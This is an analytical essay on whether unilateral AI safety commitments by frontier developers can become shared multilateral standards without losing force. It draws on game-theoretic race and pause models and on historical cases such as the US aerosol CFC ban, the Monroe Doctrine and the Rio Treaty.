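# Whether a unilateral AI safety rule can become a shared multilateral standard

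## What it means for a safety rule to be shared without losing force

A unilateral safety rule is a rule about a dangerous technology or activity that one state or company adopts without waiting for others to agree. Governments have made such rules for weapons and chemicals, and since 2023 AI companies have made them for their own products. Sometimes other actors later take up the rule and write it into a text they adopt together, such as a declaration, a technical standard or a treaty, a step called joint codification. The usual worry is dilution, in which negotiators soften the wording or the legal commitment to win signatures, and the joint rule ends up requiring less of each signatory than the original required of the state or company that adopted it. Whether that loss is avoidable depends on how the parties bargain and on what counts as a loss.

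In AI, companies make rules as well as states. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of these three has a safety framework, a published policy in which it identifies dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and commits to testing new models for them and applying particular protections if a model reaches a stated threshold. At its strictest, a framework also commits the company to holding back a model if the protections aren't ready. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, credits these companies with investing more in safety than any law required, but also observes that they revise their commitments unilaterally, as one would expect when each company writes its own rules.

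### Whose conduct the rule limits

A self-restraint rule limits the actor who adopts it. In April 1979 the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, from non-essential aerosol sprays. Thomas Gladwin, Judith Ugelow and Ingo Walter estimated in Siebert's *Global Environmental Resources* (1982) that the ban cut the American share of world emissions from about 50% to about 20%.

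With a rule for others, by contrast, one actor announces what others may not do. In the textbook case, the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, the American president warned European powers against new colonies in the Americas. A market-access rule is a domestic rule that outsiders must meet to sell or operate in the adopter's territory. The European Union's AI Act is one, since a company that sells an AI system in the Union must comply even if its headquarters are elsewhere.

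These kinds of rule overlap (a national product ban usually restrains domestic makers and shuts out foreign ones at the same time), but they differ in what other parties are asked to accept. A party with a self-restraint rule asks the others to share a burden it already bears, while a party that writes a rule for others asks them to accept a limit it may not have accepted itself. Foreign firms already have to comply with a market-access rule if they want the customers, so their governments have some reason to want a say in the wording.

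### Forms of joint codification

The loosest form is a set of parallel statements, in which each party issues its own similar text and there is no common document. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that the United States and China each supported the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI, while direct cooperation between them stayed tentative and narrow.

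A political declaration is a single text that several parties endorse without taking on a legal duty. A recent one is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on 10 November. Diplomats can be careful to avoid making such texts legally binding. The signatories of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, ruled out registering it with the United Nations. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, read this as a signal that international law did not govern the accord.

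A technical standard specifies something in detail, such as a test procedure, and firms follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. In Abbott and colleagues' scheme, standards are precise but not obligatory. Voluntary standards suit cases where everyone gains by doing what the others do. Safety is often different, because a developer may gain by skipping a test that its rivals run.

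A treaty creates legal duties for the states that join it, but treaties on AI are rare. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) found one binding instrument among the international ones it reviewed and classed the rest as soft law, meaning norms without legal obligation. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that soft law is the only kind of instrument directly available to non-state actors. A developer's own rule can therefore become part of a treaty only if a state takes it up.

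The most demanding form is a treaty with outside inspection. The standard example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that states tolerated the expense and intrusion because they firmly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. It is not clear that governments are as firmly convinced about the risks of AI.

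This order runs from less to more formal, but a rule's formality is a poor guide to how much it demands. The same non-proliferation treaty obliges its parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. That obligation is legally binding, but a breach is very hard to demonstrate. Conversely, Abbott and colleagues point out that an explicitly non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty. Abbott and Snidal (2000) emphasise in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that negotiators often choose the softer form on purpose.

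### Five measures of force

Here, force means how much a rule constrains conduct. Its five measures are stringency, bindingness, coverage, checking and durability. This is not a standard list, but it builds on the account of legalization by Abbott and colleagues, who describe legal arrangements by three features: obligation (whether the rule legally binds the parties), precision (whether it defines the required conduct unambiguously) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). They deliberately leave out how demanding a rule is, which they treat as separate from its legal form, but a study of dilution has to include it.

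Stringency is how much the rule requires beyond what the parties would do anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call nearly the same thing the depth of cooperation. They were responding to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties and inferred that enforcement hardly matters. They argue that a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes may have switched to easier music, and that a state that keeps a treaty may similarly have picked one that requires little. If they are right, a high rate of compliance with an AI commitment is weak evidence of force until someone has estimated what the signatories would have done without the commitment. Downs and colleagues propose basing that estimate on conduct at the time of signing or the trend before it, and admit that both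 are crude.

Precision helps a rule keep its force, but a more precise rule is not always a stricter one. Abbott and colleagues borrow an example from the legal scholar Fred Schauer, in which drivers normally do 50 miles per hour and the instruction "drive slowly" may slow them more than an exact limit of 55.

How binding a rule is depends on whether a party that breaks it breaches a legal duty, a public promise or nothing. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a commitment at the White House on audits and internal controls, which Duball covers in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That commitment is a public promise.

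Coverage is the share of the relevant actors and activities that the rule reaches. The number of signatories can be a misleading measure of it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts six governments and ten AI companies as backers of the Paris Declaration, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not back it.

Checking means the ways others can detect and respond to a breach. It is related to delegation but distinct from it. Abbott and colleagues rate the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union low on delegation, yet each side watched the other's missiles closely. Downs and colleagues argue that the deeper an agreement goes, the more a party gains by cheating, and the heavier the punishment needed to stop it. A rule made more stringent without better checking could therefore be less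 reliable than the milder one it replaced.

Durability is how hard it is for a party to drop or rewrite the rule. Legal form does not determine this either. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw once it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Domestic rules can be dropped faster, as when an American president revoked earlier federal AI safety requirements with a single executive order.

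### Control of interpretation

While a rule is unilateral, its author decides what it means in a given case. For example, the developer that wrote a safety framework decides whether a borderline test result reaches the threshold. Once the rule is joint, the author has to share that power, which is a loss for the author even if the wording stays the same.

The power to interpret a shared rule can go to the parties themselves or to a third party. If the joint text is vague and sets up no court or agency, each party interprets it for itself. Abbott and colleagues observe that in most areas of international relations, the actors an imprecise norm is meant to govern are the ones who apply it. *The Concept of International Delegation* treats handing interpretation to a third party as a grant of authority. It notes that precise wording makes a rule more law-like but may also leave less for the third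 party to decide. At the 1998 conference that set up the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for exact definitions of each crime to avoid delegating broad authority to the judges.

Letting a third party interpret a rule need not weaken it. In the late 1980s the European Court of Justice gave individuals more power to enforce Community law against their own governments. Britain led an attempt to curb the court at the treaty conference of 1996–97, but the attempt failed because the change needed unanimous support (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*). Whoever writes a rule and lets a third party interpret it may end up with a stricter rule than they wanted and be unable to undo it.

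### An invented example

Suppose twenty companies in the world could train a model that gives real help with making biological weapons. One of them promises not to deploy any such model until outside experts have tested its safeguards. A year later, sixteen of the twenty, including the first, jointly promise to take "appropriate measures" against biological misuse.

| Measure | One developer's promise | The promise of sixteen firms |
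|---|---|---|
| Stringency | High: no release before an outside test, even if the wait costs months | Low: most firms already do something they could call appropriate |
| Bindingness | Public promise | Public promise |
| Coverage | 1 firm in 20 | 16 firms in 20 |
| Checking | Outsiders can compare the date of the test with the date of release | Nobody could demonstrate a breach |
| Durability | The developer can rewrite it at any time | New wording needs sixteen agreements, but each firm can quietly change what it counts as appropriate |

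The rule now covers sixteen companies instead of one, but it is less strict and compliance is checked less. It is as binding as it was before, and its gain in durability is mostly on paper. Each company now interprets the rule for itself and judges its own compliance.

The joint promise could still reduce total risk by more than the first promise did, if several of the newcomers had no safeguards at all and now adopt some. The first developer can also keep its own rule and treat the joint one as a minimum. The damage comes if it lets the old promise lapse and cites the industry text instead, which a company under commercial pressure would have reason to do. The sixteen firms could also have copied the original wording and named a body to run the tests, but perhaps only seven would then have signed. The scores alone don't show whether seven firms under a strict rule would be safer than sixteen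 under a loose one.

### What going first does to the bargain

Optimists think that a first mover makes a good joint rule more likely by supplying a text that someone has already had to follow and by showing that the rule is workable. The American aerosol ban did some of this. European manufacturers could study CFC-free American products in the laboratory instead of starting with the research phase, according to Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter in Siebert's volume. Similarly, the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). But a borrowed rule can be weaker than the original. The Americans had banned non-essential uses outright, whereas European ministers settled in 1980 on a 30% cut in aerosol CFCs.

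Pessimists can cite the same ban as evidence that a first mover gives away its bargaining power and invites others to exploit it. Gladwin and his co-authors wrote that the United States had given the rest of the world a "free ride" and may have seriously eroded its own leverage. Having cut its emissions, it had less to trade and was more like a victim asking for help. Further cuts would have been enormously expensive and achieved little unless other countries acted too. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) formally analyzes the effects of one country acting alone. AI companies fear that if one firm slows down, a rival will press ahead, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) starts from this obstacle. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), rivals may slow down or speed up in response, depending on the size of the prize. A pessimist can accept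 that the first mover's text is useful and still argue that the first mover should have made a conditional commitment, a promise to follow the rule if specified others do too.

Others expect agreement, but only at the level of the least willing party. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the law of the least ambitious program. He assumed that a decision needs everyone's consent, that states act rationally, and that each cares only about its own payoff. The parties can then adopt only what the least enthusiastic of them will accept, whatever the first mover did. The assumption about consent is realistic. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus was the working rule in 79% of cases. For AI, Kerry and colleagues likewise expect bodies with a broader range of countries to have narrower common ground.

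Underdal allowed that side-payments or pressure can shift a reluctant party, and he later restricted the veto to parties whose participation is indispensable, which leaves room to design agreements around the law. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, proposed limiting membership to the countries that matter most, which keeps the rules strict but covers fewer countries. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, explored the opposite trade-off, in which a modest target keeps more countries in.

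Hovi and Sprinz add that if a joint rule stays in place until all parties agree to change it, the deciding vote shifts after adoption from the least enthusiastic party to the most enthusiastic one, which can now veto repeal. A weak joint rule might then last longer than a strict unilateral one. But this works only where parties can't easily leave, and a company that has endorsed a political declaration can withdraw with a public announcement.

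## What formal models predict

A formal model reduces a bargain to a few parties, the choices open to each, and each party's payoff for every outcome, meaning a number for how much the party values that outcome. Economists and political scientists use such models to work out when a self-interested party would adopt a rule that another party adopted first. They assume that each party makes the choice with the highest payoff for itself, given what it expects the others to do. Under that assumption, a party decides whether to follow based on what it would gain or lose by following, and a good example alone does not sway it.

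### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to keep a safety rule, such as an outside test before every release. A developer that keeps the rule gains 2 units from the added safety, and its rival also gains 2, because an accident at either company would hurt both. The developer that keeps the rule also loses 3 units from delay and lost sales.

| | Second developer keeps the rule | Second developer ignores it |
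|---|---|---|
| First developer keeps the rule | 1 each | −1 for the first, 2 for the second |
| First developer ignores it | 2 for the first, −1 for the second | 0 each |

If both developers keep the rule, each receives 4 units of safety and gives up 3, which leaves it with 1, more than the 0 it gets if neither keeps the rule. But the second developer does better by ignoring the rule whatever the first one does. It gets 2 instead of 1 if the first keeps the rule, and 0 instead of −1 if the first doesn't. A developer that goes first therefore ends up with −1 while its rival gets 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The first developer's restraint benefits its rival but gives the rival no reason to keep the rule too.

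### Three ways to make following pay

The result depends on the numbers, and changing one of them at a time shows what a first mover would need.

Suppose first that most of the cost of 3 is business lost to a rival that doesn't test. If both developers test, the cost falls to 1. Following the rule then yields 3, against 2 for ignoring it. The first mover also gets 3, so it has no reason to abandon its commitment. This game is a stag hunt. It has two equilibria, outcomes in which neither party gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both developers follow the rule, and in the other neither does, because a developer that expects its rival not to test gets 0 by ignoring the rule and −1 by following it. A visible first move leads them to the equilibrium in which both follow the rule. A joint text would then mostly serve as reassurance, and the parties would have little reason to weaken it.

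The second change adds a penalty. The cost goes back to 3, but the first mover controls a large market and can impose a loss of 2 on anyone who doesn't comply. The follower now gets 0 for ignoring the rule and 1 for following it, and any penalty above 1 would also make following the better choice. Few companies can impose such a penalty on a rival, so this version fits states with market-access rules better than it fits developers. Unlike in the stag hunt, the first mover could gain by dropping the rule once the follower complies, because it faces no penalty itself and would get 2 instead of 1. A follower who expects this has good reason to ask for a joint text that also binds the first mover.

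The third change is a conditional commitment. The first mover promises to keep the rule for as long as its rival does, and it detects a breach with probability q. If it detects one, it drops the rule too, and both get 0. The rival gets 1 if it complies. If it cheats, it gets 2 when the first mover misses the breach and 0 otherwise, an average of 2(1 − q). Complying is better only if q is above one half. More generally, q has to exceed the extra gain from an undetected breach (2 minus 1) divided by the difference between the payoffs from an undetected and a detected breach (2 minus 0). If a detected cheater also suffers the market penalty of 2, cheating yields 2 − 4q on average, and q only has to exceed one quarter.

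Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a larger model of two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI, and its detection threshold follows the same formula. In the paper's example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. The gain from cheating is 0.7 and the loss from detection is 2.2, so a detection probability of about 32% is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But at that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. A government that can accept no more than a 10% chance of a successful secret advance needs 90% detection, whatever the payoffs are. The 90% figure may be more relevant for a rule against catastrophic risks.

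Detection also has to come early enough for the response to undo the cheater's gain. The simple game assumes that it does.

### What gets into the joint text

The game models only whether the rival follows a fixed rule, but the parties to a negotiation also choose how strict the rule is and who has to sign.

Underdal's law of the least ambitious program predicts that when all parties must agree, the joint rule will be only as strict as the most reluctant party accepts. Suppose three developers would accept a test that delays each release by at most six months, three months and one month. The joint rule can then require only one month, even though the first developer already waits six. The main objection, which Underdal partly conceded, is that the law treats these limits as fixed, whereas lower costs, penalties and detection can all change them. If a market penalty makes the most reluctant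 developer willing to wait three months, the joint rule can require three months without any change in the voting procedure. The law is better at predicting the outcome of a bargain once the payoffs have settled than at predicting how a first mover can change them beforehand.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom explain shallow rules by weak enforcement, and a variation on the game illustrates their reasoning. Suppose a stricter rule doubles the safety provided by each developer that keeps it, from 2 units to 4, and raises the cost from 3 to 7, since the last improvements are usually the most expensive. If both developers keep the stricter rule, each still gets 1 (8 minus 7). But cheating now yields 4 instead of 2, so the required detection probability rises from one half to three quarters. Two developers that can detect 60% of each other's breaches could sustain the mild rule but not the strict one,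 so they would sensibly sign the mild one and have an excellent record of compliance with it.

The main objection comes from the scholars Downs and his co-authors were answering, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes. They argue that many breaches have little to do with temptation. A state may break a rule because the text is ambiguous or because it lacks the staff and money to comply, and heavier punishment fixes neither problem. A developer that can't find a qualified outside tester is in much the same position. Researchers have since tested parts of the dispute statistically, but the game can't settle it because every breach in the game is deliberate.

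The economist Scott Barrett studied who signs agreements. Gan summarises his 2003 book on environmental treaties as arguing that a treaty's terms must make both joining and complying self-enforcing. This is hard to achieve, as an example with ten developers and the original payoffs shows. Each developer that keeps the rule loses 3 units and gives all ten 2 units of safety. If all ten keep it, each gets 17, but a developer that leaves while the other nine carry on gets 18. The nine could threaten to abandon the rule if anyone leaves, but they would each lose 15 by doing so, and the developer thinking of leaving knows that. The remaining members then have the same reason to leave, one after another, until two are left. An agreement between those two is stable, because if either left, the other would be alone with −1 and would give up too.

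Barrett's remedy is to combine trade restrictions on non-members with a participation threshold, a clause that brings a treaty into force only once enough parties have joined. Suppose a country gains 1 by staying out, but each member's trade restrictions lower its payoff by 0.25. With three members, an outsider loses 0.75 and stays out. With five, it loses 1.25 and is better off joining. Each new member therefore gives the remaining outsiders more reason to join. If the treaty takes effect only after six have signed, early signatories avoid being bound by a treaty with too few members to attract others. The usual example is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which restricted trade with non-parties.

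Trade restrictions are hard to threaten credibly because they also hurt the countries that impose them. An outsider that doubts those countries will follow through has no reason to join. Restrictions on AI are also harder to enforce, because a company can sell access to a model over the internet, and customs officers can't stop that as they can a shipment of refrigerators.

Beth Simmons (2001) studied financial regulation, where one regulator was long dominant enough to change its own rules and let others react. She argued that the outcome depends on whether foreign regulators have their own reasons to copy the new rule and whether their refusal would harm the dominant market. Where copying is attractive, for example because investors trust banks that meet the tougher standard, the rule spreads with little pressure. Where foreign centres profit from looser rules at the dominant market's expense,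 the dominant regulator presses them to adopt its rule, often through an international body. The Basel accord on bank capital is one of her cases. This route appeals to a first mover because it can write the rule before any bargaining begins, which gives others less opportunity to soften it.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes a similar process in aviation. The United States and some other countries refuse entry to airlines that don't meet their safety standards, and others can later write the resulting norms into national and international law. One objection is that dominance is rare and may not last. In AI, the United States has had leverage over the makers of advanced chips because they depend on American design software. Emery-Xu et al. doubt that this leverage will last, since other countries can develop their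 own software. If two large markets set different standards, companies can use either one to get around the other's penalty.

In 1962, with the nuclear arms race in mind, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy for a first mover that can't force others to follow, a graduated and reciprocal reduction of tension. One side announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule where its rival can see it, and invites a response without making the step depend on one. It keeps enough strength to defend itself. It continues with small steps for some time even if the rival does nothing, and takes larger ones when the rival responds. In the game, this means adopting the rule in stages. A developer that adopts a tenth of the rule loses 0.1 if its rival doesn't respond, compared with 1 if it adopts the whole rule at once.

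In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival can accept every concession and give nothing back. Small steps limit the first mover's loss, but they don't change the rival's preferences. Osgood's strategy of small unilateral concessions has a better chance if the game is actually a stag hunt and the two sides have misread each other, or if the rival values the larger concessions that would follow. A deeply suspicious rival may also dismiss the first steps as propaganda.

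### Models of the AI race

Much of the disagreement about AI is over which of these games developers and states are playing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, models capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Under this classification, two companies could be playing both games at once, and a first mover might get others to adopt a testing standard but not a limit on training.

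Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish coordination problems from cases where developers profit from cutting corners. If the main problem is coordination, they expect norms and voluntary standards to solve much of it, and a first mover's standard may well spread. If developers profit from cutting corners, somebody has to reward compliance and punish breaches. They consider the second situation more likely for advanced AI, because commercial methods carry over quickly to military uses and states will compete for both. They therefore see promise in national standards for how companies deploy AI, which like-minded states could harmonise step by step, but much less in national standards for development. They compare a country that restricts only itself to someone who expects unilateral disarmament to bring world peace. They also know of no clear case in which major powers restricted a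 powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They do not choose between a non-proliferation regime, a system of verified limits and an international monopoly on the most advanced AI, because they think it is too early to tell which is most feasible.

Some models assume from the start that a unilateral safety rule won't become a shared standard. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so a country that pauses alone loses security by definition, and both countries cut safety to the minimum. The paper justifies leaving catastrophe out of this formula by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment is a prospective one. Some governments may think this way, but the model's conclusion depends on that premise being right.

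*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, reintroduces the risk of catastrophe. Two states choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. The model has separate thresholds for how bad a loss of control must look before a state pauses conditionally, provided that its rival pauses too, and before it pauses unconditionally, even if its rival races.

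The model predicts four outcomes, depending on the two states' positions. If both see the cost as high enough, both pause, and a unilateral rule needs no treaty to support it. If the cost looks somewhat lower, both prefer a joint pause to a race but fear pausing alone. A conditional commitment could help most in this case. If the two are unequal, the leader may pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to race. If both consider the cost low compared with the prize, both race, especially when they are evenly matched. Pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller, and when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state or firm prefers stronger limits when it doesn't know whether it will win, and may lose interest in them as its victory looks more likely. If so, a first mover should try to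 get its rule codified early, while the winner is still uncertain.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and asks when one firm's decision to stop would lead the other to stop. In its model, every advance raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and a firm that stops can't start again. Once the danger is high enough relative to the profit from going further, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too. If each firm sees immediately what the other does, either can then safely stop first without an agreement, because it knows its rival will follow.

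This good result depends on how quickly each firm learns that its rival has stopped, and on how much the firms trust each other. If the delay is long, they can end up in an equilibrium where both race until disaster. If each firm thinks it quite likely that the other would never stop under any circumstances, this happens in every equilibrium. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. At intermediate levels of trust, however, somewhat faster detection can make things worse, because each firm would then rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

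*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same two economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If the average hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing by every firm is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between these two values, constant racing is an equilibrium, and so is keeping pace with safety research.

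In that middle range, a first mover can't get the safe outcome by slowing down alone, because the result depends on how its rival responds. The paper works through an example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A firm slightly in the lead slows down to let safety research keep up. If its rival catches up and then slows down as well, both stay safe permanently. If the rival never slows down, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 for racing from the beginning. The loss is about 1.5%, but a firm that maximises profit won't accept it without some reason to expect its rival to slow down too. The threat to resume racing can provide that reason if the firm would notice a breach in time. Hidden internal AI models weaken the threat because a cheater can build a lead before anyone reacts. Outside evaluators who work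 inside the companies could shorten that delay. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) takes a similar view of agreements between states, judging them by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning the race.

Gan compares a pause by one country with a pause by both in the same simulated scenario. The follower starts six months behind, but because it partly copies the leader, it would need twelve months to catch up if the leader paused. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for twelve months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%, and if both pause for twelve months, it falls to 27%. In this scenario, then, a twelve-month unilateral pause achieves nearly as much as a joint one. But a joint pause can last longer. Extending it to 24 months lowers the chance to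 7%, whereas a leader that paused alone for that long would lose its lead.

These figures assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI also ends the danger from the other country's program. Without that assumption, the 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 79%.

Other unilateral rules do worse in the same model. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which slows a country's developers whenever danger rises too far. It lowers the risk from the leader's own program from 75% to 65% if one ignores the follower. But when the follower races, the ceiling raises the total risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader late, when its systems are already very capable and dangerous, and gives a less careful rival time to catch up. This is a more serious problem than exploitation in the simple game, where a unilateral rule leaves the country that adopts it worse off but never makes the world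 less safe.

A joint pause becomes harder to police over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program that starts later catches up faster. After 24 months, the follower would need less than six months to catch up instead of twelve. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth after about month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come at month 32, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never start. A joint AI rule could therefore weaken over time even if every party complied and its text never changed.

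The models differ on whether rivals should know more about each other. In an early and influential model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), information about a rival's progress can make developers take greater risks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The results probably differ partly because developers in the older model choose their level of safety only once, so they can't use what they learn to respond to a breach. The newer model's assumption that they can respond seems more realistic for a shared rule that the parties renew or enforce over several years.

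### The missing payoffs

These models don't establish which game AI developers are actually playing, because they don't measure the real cost of an outside test or a six-month delay. The result in the two-developer game depended on a cost of 3. At a cost of 1.5, each developer would gain by keeping the rule alone, and the first mover would need no followers. At a cost of 5, both would be worse off with the rule than without it, so they would have no reason to codify it. Developers know more about their own costs than anyone else does, but one that wants a weak rule has an incentive to exaggerate them.

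Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values the model assigns to national survival and strategic control. Modest changes to such inputs can greatly alter the results. If the leader expects to win 60% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last date at which the agreement holds moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% risk from surveys of researchers. They also infer from open letters and opinion polls that people increasingly see a loss of control as costly, which would favour a pause. But the payoffs in their model are those of governments, and public worry is only indirect evidence of what a government would give up.

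The number and variety of players are uncertain too. Most of the models have two players, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its model of two identical racers leaves out private companies and smaller states. More players could change the result. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Several of the models also have both a safe and a racing equilibrium. In those, even knowing the exact payoffs wouldn't be enough to predict which one the parties will reach.

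## Historical cases: doctrines addressed to other states

Unlike the models, historical cases involve real governments with real stakes. They show who asked for which wording and what the first mover did once the others had signed. But they are poor evidence of how often a unilateral rule becomes a joint one. Historians write more about doctrines that lasted than about presidential warnings that no other government took up, so a list of famous cases makes success look more common than it is.

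Comparing these cases with AI raises further problems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They warn that nobody can observe what a different policy would have done, and that the historical records may be biased. AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that it is mostly software, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

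Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. One reviewed work concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American nuclear dominance. Other states could see an AI rule as a similar attempt by the state that proposes it, whether or not computer chips resemble uranium.

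*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no perfect match. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people already propose copying their governance, which is another form of selection. His account of genetic engineering shows that a study ending in the 1970s would have been too optimistic about voluntary restraint. Laboratories everywhere observed a voluntary moratorium on certain DNA experiments in that decade, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, in violation of Chinese regulations and despite earlier calls for a moratorium.

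Each doctrine in this section was mainly meant to change what other states did, unlike a no-first-use pledge, which limits how a state uses its own weapons. Because the doctrines concern armies and debts, they are of little use for deciding how to test or monitor an AI model. They are more useful for understanding the bargain between a rule's author and the states it asks to sign.

### The Monroe Doctrine as an American rule

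President James Monroe warned against new colonies in a message to Congress in December 1823. He added that any attempt by European powers to extend their political system to the Americas would be "dangerous to our peace and safety". He and his advisers thought that Europe's monarchies were planning to reconquer the new Latin American republics, although *The Monroe Doctrine in the 1980's* (Carto, 1981) notes that historians doubt the threat was real. In return, Monroe offered to stay out of Europe's own wars and leave existing European colonies alone.

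No other state had agreed to the Monroe Doctrine, and for a century the United States applied it when it wanted to and had the power. It pressed France to abandon its puppet emperor in Mexico only after the American Civil War had ended. It did nothing about the punitive measures that European powers repeatedly took against Haiti and Nicaragua.

In 1904, some Latin American states were failing to pay their debts, and the US government feared that European governments would send warships to collect them and stay. President Theodore Roosevelt responded with what became known as the Roosevelt Corollary to the Monroe Doctrine, which said that "chronic wrongdoing" in the hemisphere might force the United States to act as an international police power. According to Wells's *The Institutional Framework of Inter-American Relations*, the United States then took over customs collection in the Dominican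 Republic in 1905, in Nicaragua in 1911 and in Haiti in 1915, and it occupied both Haiti and the Dominican Republic for years.

Without changing Monroe's words, his successors used their control of interpretation to turn a limit on European governments into a licence for their own. The republics that the doctrine was supposed to protect had no say in this.

### From Montevideo to Chapultepec

President Woodrow Wilson tried to turn the Monroe Doctrine into a shared standard during the First World War. Latin American governments showed little enthusiasm for his plan for a Pan-American pact, and in 1917 he proposed that all nations adopt Monroe's principle. He obtained only a clause in the Covenant of the League of Nations stating that nothing in the Covenant affected the validity of "regional understandings like the Monroe Doctrine". The clause named the doctrine in a multilateral treaty but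 left its meaning entirely to the United States. The US Senate then refused to ratify the treaty that contained the Covenant.

Latin American governments wanted the United States to promise not to intervene. J. Reuben Clark, an American official, made such a promise easier in 1928 by arguing in a memorandum that Monroe's doctrine concerned Europe and could not justify interventions in purely American affairs. At Montevideo in 1933, the United States voted for a convention that denied every state the right to intervene in another's affairs, but it added a reservation keeping its rights under general international law. At Buenos Aires in 1936, it accepted the principle without reservation.

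In July 1940, foreign ministers meeting in Havana moved on to common defence. They declared that an attack by an outside power on any American state was an act of aggression against all of them, but promised only to consult each other if one occurred. According to Carto, all the signatories except Argentina and Chile at least broke off relations with the Axis powers after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The Act of Chapultepec, adopted in Mexico City in 1945, added collective sanctions, including armed force, and extended them to aggressors from within the Americas.

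The United States had therefore accepted a limit on its own conduct several years before the other states in the region made a defence commitment with it. That order fits Osgood's advice to start with concessions, but the Second World War also gave every government there new reasons to want allies.

### What the Rio Treaty changed on paper

Nineteen states signed the *Inter-American Treaty of Reciprocal Assistance* (1947), usually called the Rio Treaty, which made these wartime arrangements permanent. Under Article 3, an armed attack by any state on an American state counts as an attack on all American states, and each party commits to help meet it. If the victim asks for help, each party can decide on its own immediate response until the foreign ministers meet. The ministers can then order anything from the recall of ambassadors to a trade embargo or the use of armed force.

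Article 17 lets the ministers decide by a two-thirds vote. In a dispute between American states, Article 18 excludes the states directly involved from voting. Under Article 20, the measures bind all parties, including those that voted against them, except that no state has to use armed force without its consent.

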